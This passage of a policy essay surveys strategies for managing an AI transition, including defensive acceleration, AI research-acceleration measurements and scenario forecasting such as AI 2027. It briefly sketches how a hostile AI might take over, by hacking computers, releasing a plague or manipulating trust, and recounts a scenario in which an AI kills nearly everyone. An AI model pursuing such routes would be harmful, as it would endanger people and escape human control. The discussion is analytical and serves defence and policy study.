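Vinge hoped to change the order of arrival nine years before Bostrom named the principle, by having people amplify human intelligence instead of building separate artificial minds. By 2005 he had practical reasons for this. Thousands of researchers, many of whom had never thought about a Singularity, were already working on amplification, so nobody had to persuade them to give anything up. Amplified researchers might also keep up as events approached runaway change. He accepted that this might not slow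 the transition at all, but thought it could allow some thoughtful control over it.

He also reported an objection from his friend Mike Gannis that enhanced humans would still have the aggression that evolved as their ancestors survived millions of years of violence, while a machine designed from scratch need not have it. Gannis joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

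Vinge thought this objection was valid. He answered that governments could not ban secret military research on amplification but could encourage public research, and that as many people as possible should benefit. His answer works only if the benefits spread quickly. Bostrom imagined a copied mind that goes through an intelligence explosion while everyone else remains at the human level, and that could then stop anyone else from following. Even if the rest of humanity were kind, one selfish person would be enough to cause this.

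Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a path much like Vinge's. In *d/acc* (2025), he suggests that developers build AI as tools rather than as highly autonomous agents, then connect people to it more and more closely, for example through brain-computer interfaces. The eventual superintelligence would combine machines and people. Buterin doubts that unenhanced people could stay in charge of a separate superintelligence for long. To illustrate this, in *My techno-optimism* (2023) he asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and to consider whether they could talk the child into signing a paper that sets them free.

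Coupling is a problem for this path as well. A language model can amplify a scientist's intelligence, but the improvements that make it a better assistant also bring closer a model that can do the research alone. An employer who can have a machine do the whole job has little reason to keep paying a person to do part of it. Amplification stays ahead only if a human working with a machine remains clearly better than the machine alone, or if people are willing to pay extra to keep a human involved.

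### Defensive acceleration

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's short proposal into advice for governments and funders. They distinguish three ways in which one technology can make another less harmful. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in a book chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a coal plant is one example.
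- Defensive technologies leave it as it is but reduce the damage, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

Timing also matters within a single project. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes that military officers resented the locks, installed them slowly, and may have set some of the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features often become useless when engineers add them late.

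The proposal became more modest over time. The first version of the paper called it a principle of responsible innovation and said it could still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. By the end of 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues described it as "one lens" for generating options that people should then assess more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the proposal.

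Buterin adds a concern about who holds power. He calls his version d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He complains that far too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope it behaves well. He prefers technologies that protect people no matter who is in charge. His analogy is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it survive with a weak central government. Similarly, the authorities have less reason to pursue every hacker and read everyone's messages if computers are hard to hack, and less reason to confine people to their homes if vaccines come quickly.

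Such defenses can combine to stop an airborne disease. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 59 million new ones. If filters and ventilation, already installed, halve the number each person infects to 1.5, and masks and staying home when sick cut it by another 40%, to 0.9, the tenth round would produce about 350 new cases and the outbreak would be dying out. The measures can each be imperfect, and they work even if no authority identifies the attacker. In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends this way, with most people relying on clean air and no mandates.

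He argues that the same defenses would help against a hostile AI. An AI that took over the world would presumably do so by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. Secure computers, biological defenses and better ways of checking information would block those routes. These defenses would probably be most useful against human criminals who use AI and against AI systems not far above human level. A superintelligence might find a route that nobody had thought to defend, and the more its abilities exceed ours, the less we can trust a human list of possible routes.

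### Whether policy can change the direction of research

Trying to change the order in which technologies arrive would be useless if that order were fixed. Sandberg thinks it often depends on chance. There was no strong reason why Europeans had to begin crossing oceans before anyone invented vaccines, and the opposite order could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Some inventions also lie neglected for years, as penicillin did. But deliberately changing the order is harder than showing that it could have been different.

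Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the way prices and policies affect which technologies inventors improve, as well as how much they invent. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues modeled an economy that can use a clean input or a dirty one, where scientists work on whichever promises more profit. If the dirty technology starts out well ahead, it has the larger market, so improving it is more profitable and its lead grows. A carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean research can make the scientists switch. Once clean technology has overtaken dirty, scientists keep working on it because it is more profitable, and if the two inputs are close enough substitutes, the government can stop intervening. Delay makes the switch more expensive because the dirty technology's lead keeps growing.

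Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), using patents from 80 countries. Carmakers face different fuel prices because they sell in different countries. A 10% higher fuel price, including tax, was associated with about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Companies that had mostly patented combustion technology tended to keep doing so. In the researchers' simulations, fuel prices had to rise by roughly 40% from their 2005 level for clean technology to catch up with dirty technology by about 2020. This is fairly strong evidence that a tax can redirect private research, but it also shows that an established lead is hard to reverse.

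Solar power is the most familiar success. According to Sandberg, the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubled. At that rate, cutting the price tenfold takes about ten doublings, or more than a thousandfold increase in shipments. Few people would have bought the expensive early panels without help. From 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for twenty years, which created a large market, and Chinese factories later expanded to supply it. Buterin stresses that cheap panels were not inevitable. Governments and companies paid for the research, and engineers chose to work on it, because they had known for decades that climate change mattered.

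But solar power took a long time. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and solar electricity became cheap enough to compete widely only in the 2010s. Global emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2024, so even a very successful substitute does not quickly remove the danger posed by the technology it was meant to replace. People who install solar panels also get electricity in return, whereas a company that makes its AI less useful to terrorists mostly protects people who are not its customers. Customer demand may therefore never be strong enough for the subsidies to end.

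War can speed up technological development. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each sped up their technologies by a decade or more. But he regards them as poor guides to what ordinary research funding can do, because both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and were meant to beat an enemy.

### Who can tell which technologies are protective

Inventors can misjudge the effects of their own work. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. Military censors also make mistakes. In the 1960s they let the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg tells both stories and concludes that prediction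 is unreliable, though some cases are easy; for example, a new poison that lasts for decades in the environment is clearly bad.

Nielsen is more worried, because informed people disagree even about technologies whose uses are well known. A missile shield could make war more likely even if it is meant for defense, because a country that could stop its enemy's retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and the enemy might attack before the shield was finished. Some people tell Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they would help humans keep up with AI, while others say they are obviously dangerous because a company or government could use them to influence what people think. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who vaccinates his own side and then releases the disease, although Nielsen still considers vaccines protective on the whole. Bostrom listed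 surveillance among the technologies to promote because it helps enforce the rules, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless someone finds a much better way to design it.

In most of these cases, the disagreement is about who will control the technology. A missile shield shared by every nuclear power, for example, would not make a first strike more tempting for any one of them. Buterin accepts that some technologies can be both defensive and offensive, but replies that people also disagree about what counts as freedom without giving up on the idea. That is reasonable for someone choosing what to work on, but less reassuring for a government that plans to spend billions and cannot easily change course.

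Predictions are more reliable when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew that an atomic bomb would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives before anyone had built one, because they knew how much energy a nuclear reaction releases. According to Sandberg, predictions are also more reliable if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. A protective technology is more likely to help when it acts directly on the problem, has measurable results, and builds on something that already exists. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets these conditions fairly well. Cryptographers knew what a large quantum computer could break and began working on replacements before anyone had built one. General-purpose technologies, including AI, are much harder to judge because they have so many indirect effects.

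Nielsen wants independent people with varied backgrounds to judge whether a line of research is protective, and to keep checking. He also suggests historical studies of which technologies surprised people, and perhaps prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen. Having many judges also helps when the aim is to speed something up. If ten funders independently consider a useful defensive project, and each has a 30% chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one will fund it is about 97%. The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. If each of ten laboratories has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good idea, the chance that at least one will go ahead with it is about 40%. This is one reason Sandberg prefers speeding up good technologies to relying on everyone to refrain from bad ones. But a dangerous project that is labelled as protective also needs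 only one funder.

### Paying for defenses

Customers will pay for safety when they are in danger themselves. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes, because passengers did not want to fly in one that might break apart. Nielsen points out that this incentive works badly when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on people who never bought the product. Defenses against an engineered virus or a hostile AI have this problem, so governments and donors have to pay for much of the work.

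Some of the money came from a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, that Buterin received in 2021. It funded two organizations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. Balvi pays for air filtering, ultraviolet light that kills germs, cheap tests, vaccines and software that looks for early signs of an epidemic. Buterin writes that Balvi requires these projects to be open source. By January 2025 he reported progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition that healthy indoor air matters. These early results do not show how much sooner the defenses will be ready.

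The American military research agency DARPA funded defensive AI through a competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. They found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. Finding flaws is a strongly coupled technology, since attackers can use the same skill to break in. Defenders gain only if they get the tools first and can repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, but many hospitals and small companies take months to install a repair. OpenAI has funded defensive technology as well, investing in two biodefense start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, in late 2025.

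Donors also need a way to decide which projects to fund. People are bad at judging large benefits in isolation. In one well-known study, they offered about $80 whether this would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Buterin therefore proposes a system called deep funding, in which jurors answer smaller questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third and by how much. Competing AI models extend these judgments to thousands of projects, and the system divides the money according to the models that agree best with the jurors. This could help find neglected projects that many others depend on, but it would not show whether what those projects support is protective.

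Governments can also get others to pay for defense. Buterin suggests holding owners liable if an AI takes over their computers and uses them to cause a catastrophe. Every hospital, laboratory and data center would then have a reason to secure its equipment, and officials would not have to choose which defensive products to buy. But a small firm could not pay for a catastrophe, and a severe enough one might leave no working courts, so the threat of liability would work mainly through insurers and large companies.

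The criticism Buterin found most persuasive was that there may not be time to build all these defenses first. People could do so if strong AI were half a century away, but if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they also have to slow the dangerous technology. He accepts this, and suggests that governments prepare to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two if things start to go badly wrong. He regards such a pause as a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, and the defenses would have to be ready by then.

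## Studying the likely effects before choosing a policy

Whether there is time to build defenses first depends on when superintelligence will arrive, and most other choices about the transition depend on facts that are just as uncertain. Researching these facts is itself an option, and it requires very little control because a university, a charity or a single economist can start immediately and no rival can forbid it. But research influences the transition only if its findings reach a government, company or donor before they decide, and change what they do.

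In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended strategic analysis, by which he meant mainly a search for crucial considerations. These are facts or arguments that would reverse a plan rather than adjust its details. For example, a donor who funds brain scanning might withdraw support after learning that it would bring neuromorphic AI closer, which is a case of technology coupling.

A pause in AI training might cause the hard takeoff it was intended to prevent. Suppose governments stop companies from training more capable models but let the chip factories keep running. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware and rising spending have together multiplied the available compute by nearly four each year. If this growth continued, about 14 times as much compute would be available after a two-year pause. Whoever resumed training first could use this surplus, which Bostrom calls a hardware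 overhang, all at once. Investors would probably buy fewer chips if nobody could train new models on them. Governments could also limit chips, but they would have to think of this before writing the rules.

The search for crucial considerations has no natural end, because one can cancel another. Bostrom proposed concentrating on the questions that people need to settle before an intelligence explosion and leaving the rest to their more capable successors.

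### Hanson's baseline

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should work out what will happen by default before they argue about what ought to happen. The effect of a policy is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, so anyone who ignores the default may credit a policy with something that would have happened anyway. *The Age of Em* (2016) applies this method to a world in which whole brain emulations, or "ems", arrive before any other human-level AI. Hanson assumes that nobody intervenes much and uses standard economics, physics and psychology to predict the results.

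Hanson's argument about wages is an example. An em is software, so employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, and competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of the computers and electricity that an em needs. Employers prefer copies of the most productive people, so most of the workforce descends from a few hundred originals. Factories can produce workers as well as machines, and the economy doubles in about a month instead of about fifteen years. Ordinary humans can't compete for jobs, but those who own shares or land become rich. This baseline makes the policy question much clearer: how to make sure that everyone owns something before wages collapse.

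Language models arrived first, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Because Hanson shows his steps, readers can see which of his conclusions still hold. His argument about wages needs only a worker that is cheap to copy, so it may apply to AI agents too. His many predictions about how ems would live and love depend on their having human minds, and most of those fail if the workers are language models. His baseline is also not necessarily the most likely outcome, because he deliberately leaves out government responses, and governments whose voters were losing their jobs would surely do something.

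### AI 2027 and the writing of scenarios

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a default path in much more detail, with dates. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, wrote it with four co-authors. They wrote down what they thought would happen in the next few months, then used that as the starting point for the following period. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that each step was their best guess at what was most likely to happen next. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved, and collected comments from more than a hundred readers.

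The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. Its agents are clumsy in 2025. They make its algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. An AI that codes better than any human arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and makes its AI obedient, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

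Progress was slower than the scenario predicted at first. Coding agents were supposed to score 85% on a standard test of repairing software by the middle of 2025, but the best scored about 75%. When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the 2025 predictions early the next year, they found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Progress then caught up. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by another of the co-authors, credits the scenario with predicting that coding agents would quickly take over in early 2026. By November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that events were several months ahead of the scenario (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

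That last judgment compares two different things. The scenario's figures count only how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, while Mowshowitz relied on an estimate of how fast one company's models are improving for any reason. The most important predictions also concern 2027 and later, so they can't be checked yet. Success in predicting coding agents is good evidence that the authors understand the trend in AI ability, but much weaker evidence for their claims about a superintelligence's motives, because nobody can extrapolate those from a test of repairing software.

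A scenario becomes less likely as it gains detail. If it has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, it has about an 11% chance of coming true. Yet readers tend to find detailed scenarios more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although adding the invasion could only make the scenario less likely. Anyone who uses a scenario to choose a policy should therefore ask how the policy would do if events departed from the scenario at various points.

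Kokotajlo argues that scenarios are useful mainly because they expose bad plans. In what he calls scenario scrutiny, you write out month by month who would do what under a proposal and how others would respond, then look for where it would fail. He told Lawfare that many ambitious plans fail this test. "Muddling through" is also a plan, and its supporters should have to say what it would look like.

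Kokotajlo's own work is an example. In 2026 the project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a verified international slowdown instead of predicting one. Almost nothing important happens in it until the United States and China make a deal. A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo said he regretted this. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and make a deal with China more likely. A vaguer proposal would have hidden the order of events, so nobody could have noticed that it was wrong. Still, the writers had worked through the whole scenario without correcting the order, so writing out a plan does not guarantee that its writers will find its flaws.

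Astral Codex Ten treats the written plan as a minimum standard, so a politician who proposes something else should be able to describe where it leads, and the result should be at least as good. This is a fair demand of rival grand strategies, but less fair to a modest measure, such as better laboratory security, that would help in many different futures. A detailed plan may also look better than it is because its writers decide how everyone in it behaves.

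### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters would have to guess less if they knew how much recursive self-improvement was already happening. Genewein and colleagues call tracking it a "relatively modest measure" that could have disproportionate benefits for forecasting and perhaps even for steering. Anthropic and several outside groups published measurements in the autumn of 2026, and some of them seem at first to contradict one another.

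In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company calculated the research figure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

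This measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take up 26% of a project's time and Claude now finishes them instantly. If everything else takes as long as before, the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halves the time for everything else, the project goes 2.7 times as fast. The 26% figure is compatible with either. The model also rates its own contribution, although the company plans to bring in outside evaluators.

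Other evidence from inside companies has similar problems. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that coding is only part of research. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than double a researcher's output, but some colleagues at METR disagree. Surveys of researchers are no better. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%.

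The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many ability tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'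 models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more of it. One common model makes progress proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. An observer who overlooked the extra compute would credit AI with the whole doubling. The dispute affects policy because a limit on research compute would slow the acceleration more if compute causes more of it.

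AI seems to contribute to progress at Google DeepMind as well as at Anthropic. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

AI can contribute a lot to progress even if progress is no faster than before. Suppose each new improvement takes 50% more research effort than the last, and AI raises the effort available by 50%. A company's test scores then keep climbing at their usual rate, whereas without AI the climb would have slowed. AI's contribution would be visible in a comparison with a laboratory that had no AI, but not in a comparison with the company's own past. Outsiders also can't see unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that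 the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

AI can also lead a good deal of research work without being able to do a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered a single technique, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but it suggests that people were still supplying important ideas in October.

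Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers pretraining loss, a measure that does not depend on who did the research. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his December post published the company's record of pretraining loss after OpenAI had published its own. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A related number, perplexity, is easier to picture. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss may therefore differ greatly in how much they could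 help to build a successor.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models try to reproduce published research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

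Even good measurements may not support a forecast. If Anthropic's share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line through those points reaches 51% the following February. An S-shaped curve, common when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches about 92%. Two data points are not enough to choose between these curves. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, errors grow so quickly that a middle estimate may be of little use for decisions. A planner would do better to prepare for both outcomes than for a value halfway between them.

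### Whether forecasts speed up the race

A forecast can help to bring about what it warns of. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the warning helped to start the American program that built the first one. Predictions of an intelligence explosion could likewise help to cause one by persuading investors and generals that whoever achieves it first will win everything. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, says that recursive self-improvement is "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis," The Next Web reports. He also admits that present revenue does not justify the spending, so some of the investment depends on a forecast.

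Defenders of public forecasting reply that the companies already know about the prospect of superintelligence since, as Kokotajlo says, they announce on their own websites that they are trying to build it. They learn little from a forecast such as *AI 2027*, but it may be news to voters and legislators, who are most likely to want a slowdown. This argument is persuasive about the leading companies but less so about governments and investors who had not yet taken the idea seriously, because some of them may decide to try to build superintelligence too.

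A forecast's effect depends largely on what it leads people to expect. In Grace's example of an arms race, a rival decides whether to build or hold back based on how likely it thinks disaster is. A forecast should slow both sides down if it convinces them that the winner would lose control of its AI, but speed them up if it convinces them only that the winner would rule the world. *AI 2027* offers some support for each belief, since its AI kills nearly everyone in one ending and obeys a small American committee in the other. It is hard to tell which message had more effect, because no one can observe how 2025 would have gone without the forecast.

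Measurements raise the same problem, because a detailed account of how one laboratory became faster could show others how to do it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. This is a sensible compromise, but the public has to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most.

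### The Collingridge dilemma

Research also takes time, and the technology keeps changing while people study it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Public health experts warned against leaded gasoline in the 1920s, for example, but could not prove that it was harming the public. When better evidence arrived decades later, car engines and refineries depended on the fuel, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

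An invented example shows when it pays to wait for more knowledge. Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, with equal chances, and a government must decide whether to slow development. The numbers stand for how good or bad each result would be:

| | Danger is high | Danger is low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Do not slow down | −20 | 2 | −9 |
| Learn the truth at once, then choose | 10 | 2 | 6 |

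Without further knowledge, the government should slow down, which yields an average of 3 points. If it could learn immediately whether the danger was high, it would slow down only in that case, and the average would rise to 6. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 3 points, and the government should be willing to give up as much as that to get it.

Now suppose the study takes a year and development continues in the meantime. If the danger turns out to be low, the delay does no harm and the result is still 2. If it turns out to be high, slowing down a year late is worth a smaller amount, *v*, because companies have grown, customers depend on the product and more dangerous models already exist. Waiting gives an average of (*v* + 2) ÷ 2, which is more than 3 only if *v* is more than 4. Waiting can still be the better choice if it loses some of the benefit of slowing down, but if it would lose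 more than 6 of the 10 points, the government should act before the study is finished.

Real studies can be wrong, which makes waiting less attractive. Suppose the study takes no time but gives the right answer only 80% of the time. Even if it reports that the danger is low, there is still a 20% chance of a result of −20, so slowing down remains the better choice. The government would slow down whatever the study found, so the study is worthless to it. To change the decision, the study has to be right more than five times in six. If it is right nine times in ten, it is worth 1.2 points, compared with 3 for a study that is always right. If such a study also takes a year, waiting for it is worthwhile only if slowing down afterwards is still worth more than about 7.3 when the danger is high.

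These results depend on the invented payoffs, and someone who thinks slowing down would do much more harm will find more reason to wait. But the example shows that calling for more research is itself a bet that the answer will be good enough to change the decision and will arrive while changing course is still easy. Evidence about AI has sometimes arrived late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

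A government can also slow down first and study the danger during the slowdown. Suppose it does this for a year and resumes if the danger proves low, in which case the delay reduces the value of the outcome from 2 to 0. The average is then 5, which is better than the 3 from slowing down permanently and close to the 6 from perfect knowledge. Biologists did something similar when they paused their work on recombinant DNA. Collingridge also recommended choices that people can easily correct if they prove mistaken.

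However, the slowdown must still allow the study. A ban on building more capable models could leave researchers with nothing new to test, much as the recombinant DNA rules made it harder to measure the risk. Somebody must also have the authority to stop development quickly and to let it start again. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and two more to repeal it cannot impose a one-year slowdown.

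## Preparing institutions for decisions that cannot wait

A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can still respond quickly to a crisis if it passes the law beforehand. Such preparation requires little control over the transition itself. Governments can train officials, settle points of law and plan for emergencies whether or not anyone slows AI down, and mostly without a rival's consent. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organization that studies how to handle very fast AI progress, make the most detailed case for this preparation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, and that people would then face many decisions that are hard to reverse.

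One thought experiment compresses the last century into a decade. Physicists test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The speed matters because people can't think ten times faster to match it, and because many institutions keep to fixed schedules. In 2020, American regulators met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce the meeting at least 15 days ahead. In the accelerated decade, a month's delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

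### A century in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the compute available for running AI models was growing 2.5-fold a year, and that the number of equally capable copies a given amount of compute could run was growing tenfold, so the "AI population" was growing 25-fold a year. This growth hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research, but that stage can end abruptly. If humans contribute 100 units of research and AI contributes 1, at these rates the total rises from 101 to 129 after one year and to 733 after two.

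Growth this fast can't last, partly because the largest training runs will eventually need more electricity than anyone can supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give two scenarios for the decade after AI's research effort matches that of humans. In the conservative one, training runs stop growing and AI does not start improving its own software in a self-sustaining loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive one, which includes the loop, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade. They think such a loop is about as likely as not.

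More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress. The footnotes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* use a standard economic model to allow for this:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

The first exponent reflects duplicated work: ten times as many researchers make progress only 5.6 times as fast. The second reflects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces growth 5.3 times slower. To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual rate, to keep up with the growing difficulty. Over a decade this comes to

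21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

so a century of progress in a decade takes about 620 times as much research effort. The conservative scenario supplies far more than that, enough in this model for over 300 years of progress. Research also needs laboratories and experiments, which AI can't multiply as easily as it can multiply thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still meets easily. They also expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science racing ahead of fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

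In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a more serious difficulty, which they credit to Phil Trammell. A huge number of AI researchers might soon run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for one experiment to finish before planning the next. If extra effort pays off only logarithmically, a ten-million-fold increase raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to about 19.6%. That is 13 times as fast, just above the target, but the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They admit that the case is then no longer clear. Their conclusion therefore depends less on the number of AI researchers than on how much research can be done in parallel.

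MacAskill and Moorhouse call this rapid progress a technology explosion and distinguish it from a later industrial explosion. Factories have always needed workers, so industry could not grow much faster than the workforce for long. If robots could build more robots, factories and power plants, industrial output might double every few years or even months. It would also have a long way to grow, since people use energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The start would be fairly gradual because people would have to build the first robots, and in 2025 the best general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person." An industrial explosion could also shift power between countries, because one that saved more and ignored environmental damage might outgrow its rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear this would favor autocracies over democracies.

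### Which challenges can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would greatly affect how well the future goes. These include an AI takeover, engineered viruses, swarms of insect-sized drones, extremely persuasive AI, and lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes very hard to reverse. Some are opportunities, such as enough wealth to make everyone rich. Others come from industrial growth. If fusion plants produced half as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees without any greenhouse gases.

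MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should start now on any challenge that will arrive before superintelligence can help, and on any that people can deal with only during a period that will end before then. Such a period might end because an early treaty sets a lasting precedent, because new institutions take years to build, or because the people who will gain the most power become known and start to resist limits on it. This is a reply to skeptics who think only alignment needs preparation, even if the other challenges are real, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make those challenges irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better.

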